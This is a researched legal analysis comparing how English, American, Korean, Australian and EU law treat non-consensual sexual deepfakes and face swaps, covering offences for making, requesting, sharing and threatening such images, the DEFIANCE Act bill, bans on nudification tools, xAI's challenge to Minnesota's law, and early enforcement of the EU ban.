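| England and Wales | 6 months | 6 months, or 2 years if done to cause distress or for sexual gratification | No general offence |
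| South Korea | 7 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| Australian federal law | Not covered | 6 years, or 7 if the sharer also made the image | Not covered |
| EU directive on violence against women | Countries may choose | Countries must allow at least 1 year | Countries may choose |

### Making a video and keeping it

Creating intimate deepfakes of people without their consent became a crime in England and Wales on 6 February 2026, when the government brought into force an offence that the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* had introduced the previous summer. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), critics accused ministers of delaying until the Grok scandal prompted them to act.

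A person commits the offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of another adult who does not consent, without reasonably believing that she does. This is an image that appears to be, or to include, a photo or film of her in an intimate state, but isn't just a real photo or film of her. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the maker showed it to anyone or that she was upset, so English law treats even a secret fake as a wrong to the target. The maker has a defence if they can prove a reasonable excuse, and the government must review within two years how that defence is working.

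The penalty is light. Prosecutors must also bring a case within three years of the offence and within six months of having enough evidence, so a target who finds out late may have no case. If somebody made a video in March 2026 and the target discovered it in April 2029, prosecutors could no longer charge him with making it.

South Korea went further in 2024, when parliament raised the maximum sentence and removed the requirement to prove that a maker intended to distribute the video. Until then, a maker could defend himself by saying that it was only for his own use. Australia's federal law covers only transmitting such videos, although the state of Victoria also punishes making them.

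### Asking somebody else to make it

Many people who want a face swap never touch the software, because they pay a maker or find a volunteer.

The same English law makes it a crime to request such an image, with the same maximum sentence as for creating one. The offence applies even if nobody makes the image, and wherever the person receiving the request is. Agreeing to an offer or complying with its conditions counts as a request. If a maker on 4chan tells people to post a picture and choose one of three scenes, a user in Leeds who does so has probably committed the offence, even if the maker lives abroad and ignores him.

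It is less clear how the offence of requesting an image applies to a chatbot. The offence covers requests made to "a particular person or persons", or available to people generally, and a chatbot isn't a person. Someone who uses a chatbot to make a nude image from a woman's photo has probably created the image himself, but the law doesn't define "creates", and no court appears to have ruled on the point.

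The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not make it a crime to ask for a face-swapped video. A buyer who commissions one in the United States and keeps it to himself has not published anything, though prosecutors could try to treat him as an accomplice if the maker posts it.

### Sharing it

Most of these laws forbid sharing, but they differ on how many people must see the image. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" a digital forgery using an online service. The Congressional Research Service briefing *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that the Act defines neither "knowingly" nor "publish". Posting a video on a public site surely counts. Sending it to one friend in a private message might not, although the target may care more about that friend seeing it than about a thousand strangers seeing it.

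In English law, the offence is to "share" the image, which includes showing it to a single person. The EU directive, adopted in 2024, is narrower. It requires member states to punish people who create or alter sexual images of someone without consent and then make them accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to write it into their own laws, and can go further.

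The TAKE IT DOWN Act is clearer about people who agreed to only part of what happened. Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to someone else, doesn't establish consent to publishing it. The Bangladeshi woman whose former boyfriend sent their playful app-made videos to her husband would have a much stronger case under that rule than under one based only on whether she took part.

If the person depicted is under 18, the maximum American prison sentence rises to three years, and the prosecution must show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to gratify someone's sexual desire. Separate laws on child sexual abuse images carry much heavier penalties.

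Many US states have their own laws. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to fakes in 2019, but it only covers people who intend to coerce, harass or intimidate. California passed a law that year letting the people depicted sue. Ohio still had no law specifically about deepfakes in September 2026, according to Cole (2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Ohio prosecutors therefore have to rely on general offences such as harassment, or pass the case to federal authorities.

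### Threatening to share it

A law against publishing alone would miss a blackmailer who never posts anything. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, threatening to publish a digital forgery of an adult in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress carries up to 18 months in prison, compared with up to two years if the image is real. Congress evidently considered threats with real images more serious, but a fake may be just as frightening to a target whose relatives would believe it.

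In England the maximum is two years in either case. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which Parliament amended to cover these threats, the prosecution needn't prove that the image exists. It must prove that the person making the threat intended the target, or somebody who knows her, to fear that he would carry it out, or was reckless about whether they would. This makes the law useful against extortion by face swap, since a scammer can threaten hundreds of people before making a single video.

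### Possessing or watching it

South Korea punishes people who possess, buy, store or watch sexual deepfakes with up to three years in prison. The argument for punishing viewers is that they create the demand and that each new viewer adds to the target's suffering. One objection is that police can't detect most viewing without searching people's devices, and somebody may open a file without knowing what it is or that it is fake. Another is that the law treats a man who watched one clip as the same kind of offender as the man who made it, although the lower maximum sentence for viewers partly separates them.

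A similar American law would face a constitutional challenge. According to Cole, a federal appeals court panel held in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated sexual abuse images of children at home, as long as no real child appears in them. A face swap shows a real person, so the ruling doesn't settle the question, but it suggests that American judges are reluctant to punish people for what they keep at home.

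England has no general offence of possessing a sexual fake of an adult, but a court can make an order taking the images away from someone it has convicted. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) tells prosecutors to consider asking for such an order early in a case. Tang (2026) explains in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 also lets courts order an offender to delete the images or take them down from the internet, and that disobeying is a crime.

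### Why some laws require harm

In England, a 2015 law made sharing real intimate images without consent a crime only if the sharer intended to cause distress. The barristers' chambers 5KBW writes that this requirement was considered an important factor in low prosecution rates. Since January 2024, it has been a crime to share an intimate image without consent and without reasonably believing there is consent. Intent to cause distress now only raises the maximum sentence, as does sharing for sexual gratification.

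The old rule, which covers only people who set out to hurt the target, looks especially unsuitable for face swaps. It would excuse most of the buyers on MrDeepFakes and the makers in the Monash interviews, since the buyers didn't mention revenge or blackmail and many of the makers said they were joking.

The case for requiring harm is strongest in the United States, where a sexual image counts as speech and the First Amendment limits what the government can punish. Without that requirement, a law might punish someone who shares a picture without knowing that anyone objects, or a journalist who publishes one as evidence. But legislators can protect those people in other ways, as England does with its defence of reasonable excuse. The Constitution doesn't clearly require harm either. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld a state law on real intimate images that had no harm requirement.

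Congress compromised by requiring the prosecution, when the person depicted is an adult, to show that publication either was intended to cause harm or did cause it, including psychological, financial or reputational harm. This covers someone who posts a face swap as a joke and devastates the target, but it can produce odd results. For example, two men seeking praise from other users might post equally explicit face swaps of two different women. One woman's colleagues find the video and she becomes depressed. The other woman never hears of hers, and nobody who knows her sees it. The first man has committed a federal crime and the second probably hasn't, though both would be guilty in England.

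### The first American cases

The first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a man from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with real and fake nude images, according to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He sent fakes of one woman to her co-workers and used other fakes to threaten victims' mothers. He also made sexual images of local boys. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone.

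A judge sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026. The new Act must account for only a small part of that sentence, although headlines credited it. Publishing a forgery carries at most two years when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child, and he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Act became law on 19 May 2025, so only the last few weeks of his campaign could have violated it.

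Cole also reports that local police first charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025 and released him, and that he went on harassing the women. More charges followed in April, but the FBI did not arrest him until June.

Two cases from New York will be a better test of the Act, because neither man faces any other charge. In May 2026, prosecutors accused one man of publishing at least 360 albums of fakes of about 90 women, and another of publishing about 113 albums of about 50 women, some of them not public figures. Users had viewed the first man's albums millions of times. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, each faces up to two years in prison if convicted. Both men are presumed innocent. Prosecutors counted only albums posted since 19 May 2025, because a criminal law can't apply to acts committed before it existed.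 The Act therefore doesn't cover most of the 43,000 videos that Han and colleagues counted on MrDeepFakes in 2023, unless somebody posts them again.

In June 2026 the US government used the Act to seize two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos of women, including heads of state, athletes and journalists (US Department of Justice, *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). Italian police had alerted US authorities to the site, and the Americans shared their evidence with France, where police arrested a suspect in Nice on 10 June and seized cryptocurrency.

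This was the first domain seizure under the Act. To issue the warrant, a federal judge had to find probable cause that people were using the domains to commit crimes under the Act. That standard is far lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and nobody had yet argued the other side. A defendant at trial could still claim that an image of a head of state is a matter of public concern, which the Act exempts. A court would probably reject that argument for a collection that users could browse by tags such as "degradation", but a single sexual caricature of a president would be a harder case.

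Australia has used fines as well as criminal law. In September 2025, its Federal Court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of well-known Australian women on MrDeepFakes, in a civil case brought by the online safety regulator.

### Who could sue under the DEFIANCE Act

A criminal case depends on the police and prosecutors, while a lawsuit lets the target act for herself, with a lower standard of proof and the prospect of compensation. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't expressly allow targets to sue, although a court that convicts someone under it must order him to compensate the victim.

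A separate federal law of 2022 lets people sue over real intimate images, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers fakes. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General, sets out both sides. In 2025 Congress created separate crimes for real and forged images and left the 2022 law unchanged, which suggests that the 2022 law covers only real ones. But the 2025 Act defines a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the term the 2022 law uses.

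The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would settle this by amending the 2022 law. The target could sue anyone who knowingly did any of the following without her consent, if that person knew she hadn't consented or recklessly ignored the question:

- made the forgery, or possessed it, intending to disclose it
- disclosed it
- solicited and received it
- made it for any purpose, if the maker also knew, or recklessly ignored, that this harmed her or was reasonably likely to

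The bill therefore covers the private maker and the buyer, whom the criminal law leaves out. It doesn't cover somebody who only watches.

A successful claimant could recover either her actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum of $150,000. The fixed sum would rise to $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Courts could also award punitive damages and legal costs, order the defendant to delete the images, and let the target sue under a pseudonym. She would have ten years to sue from discovering the violation, or from turning 18 if that came later. Videos on MrDeepFakes sold for $87.50 on average, so the maker and the buyer could each owe about 1,700 times the price in fixed damages.

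She can collect those sums only if she can find the person and he has money. According to the bill's findings, victims may be unable to work out who made an image. Many makers use pseudonyms or live abroad, and the bill gives no new way to identify them. It would be most useful against a former partner, a classmate or a colleague.

The House of Representatives has not voted on the DEFIANCE Act. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) reports that the bill is "held at the desk", meaning that the House has received it but not sent it to a committee. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) describes a renewed campaign on 17 November, led by Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online. The campaign group Fight for the Future warns that the bill will have to start again if the House doesn't act before Congress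 adjourns. The Senate passed an earlier version in July 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

### One face swap in an American court

Suppose a man takes a scene from a studio's pornographic film and replaces the performer's face with that of a former colleague, a teacher who has never been in the public eye. He posts the video on a pornography site under the teacher's name. The video is convincing and isn't labeled as fake. The performer agreed to make the film, which the studio sells. A distinctive tattoo on her shoulder is visible throughout. Both women find the video and are distressed. Everyone involved lives in the United States.

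The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects an "identifiable individual", meaning someone who appears in whole or in part in an intimate image and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark, is displayed in connection with it. It defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of such a person that was made or altered with software and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, couldn't distinguish from an authentic image of that person. These requirements are the same for the woman whose face is used and the woman whose body is used.

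| Requirement | Teacher (target) | Performer |
|---|---|---|
| She appears in whole or in part | Yes, her face | Yes, her body |
| A distinguishing feature is displayed | Yes, her face | Yes, her tattoo |
| Somebody used software to make or alter the image | Yes | Yes |
| It looks like an authentic image of her | Yes | Doubtful |
| She didn't consent to publication | Yes | Yes |
| She didn't voluntarily expose what it depicts in a public or commercial setting | Yes | Probably fails |
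| It isn't a matter of public concern | Yes | Yes |
| Publication was meant to harm her, or did | Yes | Yes |

The teacher's case is strong. The exception applies only to what the identifiable individual herself exposed, and the teacher exposed nothing, so it would not protect the maker even though the body in the video had already appeared in a commercial film. Prosecutors could charge him, and on conviction he would face up to two years in prison, have to compensate her, and forfeit any proceeds and the equipment he used.

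Someone who wrote "FAKE" across a face-swapped video could argue that no reasonable viewer would think it authentic. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill, would explicitly rule out that argument by making labels and context irrelevant. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't mention labels, so a court would have to decide whether "viewed as a whole" includes the label or only the picture beneath it.

The performer has two difficulties. A reasonable viewer would take the video for an authentic image of the teacher, because it shows the teacher's face on the performer's body, and the performer exposed her body in a commercial setting. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the exception for such exposure, which seems designed to protect lawful pornography, is ambiguous in practice. One ambiguity could help the performer. She exposed "what is depicted" if that phrase means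 her naked body, but not if it means the finished scene, in which another woman seems to be having sex. The narrower reading looks more natural, though no court appears to have chosen between them.

She also can't rely on the Act's separate offence of publishing real intimate images, because it has the same commercial exception and requires that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy when somebody obtained or created the image. If the studio had deceived her about where the film would appear, she could argue that she hadn't exposed herself voluntarily. One company promised women that it would sell their videos only to collectors in New Zealand, and those women might have made that argument.

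She has a stronger claim when she asks a platform to remove the video, because the Act's removal rules have no exception for commercial pornography. She may be able to hold the platform to the 48-hour deadline even if the maker committed no crime against her.

The teacher could sue under her own state's law or under the 2022 federal law, though it is unclear whether the federal law covers fakes. The performer might do best in California, where a 2019 law gave people the right to sue if they were shown in an "altered depiction", meaning a performance they actually gave that someone later altered. That definition fits her situation, but no published decision appears to have applied it to a replaced face.

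The DEFIANCE Act would help the performer in one respect, because its definition includes an image that falsely represents a person "in whole or in part". But it still requires the image to look like an authentic one of her. The 2022 law also bars claims over commercial pornography unless it was produced by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion, and the bill would extend that bar to forgeries. The maker could even invoke the bar against the teacher, arguing that his video is still mostly a commercial film. A court would probably reject that argument, since the bill's findings describe putting one person's face on another's body as the problem it is meant to address. The performer would have a harder time overcoming the bar.

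The studio doesn't need any of these definitions because it owns the copyright. It can send a removal notice, and it can sue if it has registered the film. If it registered in time, it can claim up to $150,000 for a wilful infringement, the same amount the DEFIANCE Act would offer the teacher. The maker might plead fair use, but that defence is weak for reposting a whole scene with a new face.

### The same video in England

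If the same people lived in England, prosecutors could charge the maker with creating the video and with sharing it. Posting it on a pornography site is good evidence that he shared it for somebody's sexual gratification, a purpose that raises the maximum sentence to two years. A jury that wasn't convinced of that purpose could still convict him of the basic offence of sharing without consent. The teacher wouldn't have to prove that the video had harmed her.

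She would have no equivalent of the DEFIANCE Act to sue under. She could claim misuse of private information, and the maker would presumably reply that the video reveals nothing true about her. That reply may not work in England, where the Court of Appeal said in 2006 that the question is whether information is private, not whether it is true. It is unclear how judges would apply that to a body that isn't hers. Harassment law could also help, but it requires a course of conduct, and one upload might not be enough.

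The performer has more protection on paper than she would in the United States. The sharing offence applies to a film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, and this film shows her. Viewers don't have to be able to identify her, although the police would need some way to establish that the body is hers. The maker would rely on an exemption for images already shared publicly with the person's consent. She could answer that the studio had shared a different film, since the version with the teacher's face had never appeared before.

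For the creation offence, she would have to show that the video appears to include a film of her. The tattoo would help, at least with people who know it. The law excludes some edits to a film of a person, such as changes that reveal no more of the body and add nobody new. A face swap adds someone new, so that exclusion shouldn't protect the maker. This reading is based only on the text of the law. The creation offence is only ten months old, and no court appears to have considered a performer's complaint under either offence.

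English law also gives performers some control over recordings of their work, but the performer in the original film may have signed those rights over to the studio, and it is unclear whether a pornographic scene counts as a "dramatic performance" under the law. In England, the studio can sue for copyright infringement without registering its copyright. In both countries, the studio has the most settled claim of the three, and it would have the same claim if the maker had uploaded the film unaltered.

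## Can the tools themselves be banned?

Laws against making or sharing a sexual fake deal with one offender at a time, usually after the image exists. In 2026 the European Union, Britain and Minnesota also acted against the software, so that the people who supply it can be liable.

### Why lawmakers turned to the tools

In February 2026, three women told Minnesota legislators that a man they had trusted had used AI to make fake sexual images of them. Jessica Guistolise said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had made fake images of more than 80 other women. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while recovering and helping to identify and notify the other victims.

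The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes this testimony and defends the ban that followed. In it, the state's lawyers argue that older laws help only if somebody sees the image, the platform has a way to remove it, and the state can identify and prosecute a human offender. RAINN, an anti-violence charity, told legislators that more than half of victims don't know who made their images. The problem of unidentified offenders doesn't apply to the Minnesota women, who knew the man, or to the many targets whose images came from a friend or an acquaintance.

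A better reason to ban the tools is that they have far fewer suppliers than customers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found signs that a small number of operators run many of the busier sites, so stopping one could affect many users. But suppliers can move abroad, so the Internet Watch Foundation's *CSA partners from around the world join forces*, a joint appeal by child-protection groups, asks governments everywhere to prohibit the tools within two years.

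European lawmakers weren't sure whether the tools were already illegal. After the Grok scandal, more than 50 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to clarify this, according to Digital Watch's *EU lawmakers push limits on AI nudity apps*. Michael McNamara, one of the members who led Parliament's work on the new rules, told Euronews (2026) that people saw "a lacuna in the law".

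The United States has no federal ban on the tools, so the FTC has relied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In May 2026 the agency sent warning letters to 12 nudification sites about their duty to remove images on request. But a site could meet that duty and keep making new fakes, and few of the people depicted would know which site to contact. A site could also argue that it publishes nothing when it gives a picture only to the customer who ordered it.

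### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices the Act prohibits. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent.

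Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular generation or manipulation. Posting a holiday photo doesn't meet this test, nor does having agreed to an earlier fake. The consent must come from the person depicted, whereas nudification sites typically ask the customer to confirm it. According to the regulation's recitals, its opening explanatory notes, a tool built to make intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A service for adults who want such pictures of themselves could therefore be legal.

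The ban covers only realistic depictions that expose intimate parts, so it wouldn't cover cartoons or ordinary bikini edits of the kind Grok made in January 2026.

Face swaps raise a harder question, because the law has an exception for altering material that is already sexual. A change to such material doesn't count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of any intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity. The recitals' examples are changing a background, adding a heading and improving the contrast. The operator of a sexual face-swap service could claim this exception, since a swap leaves the body and the acts unchanged.

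That claim should fail for the target. She wasn't in the base video, so the result is new material that appears to show her in a sexual act. Under the recitals, a realistic depiction needn't match the person's real appearance. The performer has a much weaker case, because the swap shows no more of her body than the original did. No court or regulator appears to have considered either question.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, however, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €5 billion could owe up to €350 million, while a nudification business with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €280,000. Companies that exist only to provide the banned service may therefore face the smallest fines. Authorities can also order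 a company to withdraw its system from the market, which could hurt these companies more than a fine.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard?

A company breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make this material. It can also break the ban with a system that has other purposes, if the system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get the material without significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

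Users of a system are liable under the ban only if they use it to make such material. The AI Act also does not cover private, non-professional users, so a man who nudifies a colleague's photo at home could be prosecuted only under his own country's criminal law, if it covers him.

Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, criticised the drafts of the ban as vague. The final version partly addresses this criticism. Its recitals list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. The recitals also describe measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

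That still leaves companies guessing how much is enough. If users ask a popular chatbot for a million prohibited images in a month and its filters stop 99% of them, 10,000 still get through. The company could call that a sufficient reduction, while a regulator could reply that it isn't reliable prevention. A fixed percentage would be clearer, but it would soon be out of date, and companies might do no more than meet it. The vagueness matters less for nudification sites, because they exist to make these images.

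### Britain's offence

Britain has chosen to use criminal law against the tools. New sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 deal with making or supplying "purported intimate image generators". English law could already punish people who make a fake or ask for one, and the new sections add those who supply the software.

The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published on 15 October 2026, describes the offences as covering tools that create or share fake intimate images. It is guidance for chief officers of police and the heads of the specialist forces for the railways, defence sites and civil nuclear sites.

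A criminal offence can apply to an individual who runs a site even when there is no company for a regulator to fine. But the police have to find out who that person is, and many operators hide their identities or live abroad.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's law took effect on 1 August 2026, after 197 legislators voted for it and one against. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting people use a tool to "nudify" an image. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person didn't show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the person depicted.

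Minnesota's AI nudification ban provides for civil penalties of up to $500,000 against companies and allows victims to sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

The law is broader than the European ban. It has no exception for consent, and the state reads it as covering a fully clothed person whom the software shows in brief swimming trunks. It makes a company liable without proof that the company knew about the image or was careless. But it does not cover work that involves a human creator's "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment", such as editing a photo by hand.

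| Case | European ban | Minnesota law |
|---|---|---|
| A site that turns any clothed photo into a nude | Illegal | Illegal |
| The same site, with proof that the person depicted consents | Legal | Illegal |
| An AI edit that puts a clothed person in swimwear | Usually legal | Illegal, on the state's reading |
| A general image generator whose good filters sometimes fail | Legal if the safeguards are adequate | Illegal each time they fail |
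| A realistic fake that a skilled person edits by hand | Outside the ban | Exempt |
| A sexual face-swap app, as regards the target | Probably illegal | Probably illegal |
| A sexual face-swap app, as regards the performer | Probably outside the ban | Outside the law |

The last row follows from Minnesota's definition, because the original footage already showed the performer's body. The skill exemption could also matter for face swaps. Using a service that inserts a face into a ready-made clip takes almost no skill, but a hobbyist who spent days on a single video, like many makers on MrDeepFakes, might claim to have used a good deal of skill.

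### xAI's case

xAI, the company that makes Grok, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026. It accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of real people without consent. Its objection is that the First Amendment doesn't allow this way of doing it.

xAI argues that images are speech and that the law singles them out by what they show. American courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to such a law, which means that the state must have a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive means of serving it. According to xAI, less restrictive means already exist, namely Minnesota's earlier deepfake law and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act.

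The company also argues that the ban covers too much lawful expression. It applies to pictures without nudity and to images that consenting adults make of themselves, and it has no exception for work of political, scientific, journalistic, artistic, medical or religious value. One of xAI's examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

Finally, xAI objects to being held liable for images it has tried to prevent. It prohibits users from nudifying real people, and says that in 2026 it has suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse images. It has also sued users who it says evaded its blocks. None of these measures would be a defence under Minnesota's law.

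### The state's answer

Minnesota replies that xAI isn't speaking when it supplies an image generator, since xAI's complaint describes the results as images and videos "that users create". The state adds that xAI can hardly defend its users' right to make nudified images when it bans and sues users for doing so.

The state argues that the law regulates what a tool can do, not ideas. Its lawyers quote an appeals court that compared trafficking in tools for breaking copy protection to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores. The court reasoned that the books inside don't make selling the picks a form of expression. The state therefore wants courts to apply "intermediate scrutiny", which doesn't require a law to use the least restrictive means of achieving its goal.

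The state also answers each example. It argues that a swimmer who poses in trunks, unlike a person in a coat, has chosen to show that much of his body. The law exempts parody because it covers only images that a reasonable person would believe. The strongman's creator could use ordinary editing software, and an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The state compares the laws that xAI prefers to putting out buckets in a flooding room when somebody could stop the leak. It adds that xAI admits it can switch off the nudifying feature selectively.

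The comparison with lock picks works well for a site that only undresses people in photos. It is less convincing for a general image generator, because deciding whether the generator has broken the law requires looking at what its pictures show. The state's lawyers respond that a rule can require some evaluation of speech and still be content-neutral, which the Supreme Court has accepted in other settings.

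The answer about consent is weak because a performer who wants to license a realistic AI double of herself can't get the same thing by taking a photo. The European law shows that a ban can allow this. The answer about parody covers only unrealistic parody, but some effective satire is realistic.

Liability without fault may be the most vulnerable part of Minnesota's law. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that a city couldn't punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it. Kosseff (*Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, 2026) suggests that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before it is liable. Minnesota could fix this by adding a defence for companies with adequate safeguards, but it would then have to define "adequate", a problem Europe also faces.

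### What the courts have decided

Minnesota can enforce the law while the case continues, but the courts have not yet decided whether it is constitutional. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August. On 4 September, the federal judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), he reasoned that xAI's wait of almost three months after the governor signed the law "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", and that the public interest favoured the state.

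On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put Minnesota's law on hold during xAI's appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The one-sentence order gave no reasons. Judges who grant such an order normally think the appeal has some chance, but the order doesn't decide whether the law is constitutional. No later ruling appears to have followed by early December, so Minnesota enforced its ban for two months at most, too short to show whether it worked.

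### General generators, open models and face-swap software

Sites that advertise undressing people in photos are easier to ban than the technology they use, because the same general models can also make film scenes and advertisements. A service can offer one of these models as a nudifying tool with little more than a web page.

The European ban covers general image generators by requiring safeguards, and Minnesota's law covers them by imposing liability for the result. The companies that run these generators can comply most easily, because every request passes through their own computers, where they can refuse it, block the result or suspend the user. The European Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Commission also supervises AI built into the largest platforms. The Commission would therefore handle Grok on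 X, while national authorities would handle most nudification sites.

Open models are harder to control because anybody can run them on their own computer, where the developer can't see what they ask for. The European rules account for this only partly. They require corrective measures that are reasonable for the way a system was released, and developers aren't held responsible if people can get the banned material only after significant technical modification. If a developer filters sexual material out of the training data and hobbyists later retrain the model on such material, as 4chan users did with a video generator, the responsibility probably moves to whoever offers the retrained version. Article 5 applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component of a system, so a model file on a hosting site may fall outside the ban until somebody builds a usable tool around it.

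The Next Web reports that AI Forensics found "virtually no safeguards" against uploading or running such tools on a large site that hosts open models. Only 3% of the tools it audited there moderated their own output. Bouchaud, who led the work, said that most of those tested could make non-consensual intimate images and that "users are actually using it for these purposes". The European law covers any AI system that somebody puts into service, including an unnamed demonstration on a hosting site, so The Next Web is too pessimistic about the law's wording when it concludes that the bans target named consumer apps and miss the hosted models. Its conclusion is fair as a prediction about enforcement, because regulators will find a famous app long before they find thousands of small tools.

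Face-swap software has more lawful uses than nudification tools do. It is used in film-making and satire, and to protect witnesses. A phone app that offers its own library of film clips can comply with a ban on pornographic swaps by leaving pornography out of the library. An online service that accepts any base video would have to check the footage, and software that recognises pornography is a mature technology. Free software that runs on a person's own computer has no operator to check the footage. Its developers could build in a filter, but other people could remove it by editing the code. A law that held developers strictly liable for every later use would probably end the lawful projects first, because their developers work under their own names.

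### The first days of the European ban

On the morning the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy, according to a check by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU, according to the web-traffic firm Similarweb. Even perfect enforcement in the EU would therefore affect only about a sixth of their traffic.

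The researchers tested ten sites by uploading a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid using a real person's photo. None of the sites rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The main safeguard was a checkbox or pop-up where customers confirmed they had consent. Shultz said that the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026).

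The test has a weakness that its designers acknowledge. The ban protects identifiable people, and the woman in the picture didn't exist, so undressing her broke no rule. A site could in theory accept invented faces and refuse real ones. Nothing suggests that these sites do, but confirming that would require a real person's photo. Mantzarlis proposes that regulators either get full access to how the sites process uploads or set up a legally protected scheme for testing them with pictures donated by volunteers.

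Other reports of "nine out of ten" probably refer to the same check. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) attributes the figure to work that a German think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation, did for Green members of the European Parliament. Shultz holds a fellowship there, and the traffic figures match. The Greens want tougher enforcement, but that is little reason to doubt the result, because anyone can check whether a website opens.

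The tenth site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be offline. This would fit a ban that mainly affects businesses within reach of a European authority, though it is only one site. An earlier national measure was also limited. In October 2025, according to MLex, Italy's data protection authority banned one nudification service from processing Italian users' personal data. Fourteen months later, nine large sites were still open to Italians.

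The researchers' check on the first day can't show what enforcement will achieve, because regulators had had little time to act. But the EU had published the law on 24 July, so operators had more than four months to add safeguards or leave, and nearly all of them did neither.

Authorities may get further by pressing the companies that the sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, that at least two sent photos to an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Meta was running ads for the platform behind one of them. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 earlier ads for such tools on Meta's services during 2025. The Commission has sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta about how they prevent the spread of these tools. Unlike most of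 the sites, those firms have European offices and a great deal to lose.

Traffic would be a better measure of the ban's effect than the number of sites that still open, but the existing figures don't give a consistent baseline. Indicator reported just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's count from early 2026 works out to about 54 million a month for its ten busiest. Because the lists differ, the 38 million visits in October 2026 can't be used to show growth or decline. The most useful comparison would be between the 6.3 million EU visits to the same ten sites in October and a later count, with visits from outside the EU as a control.
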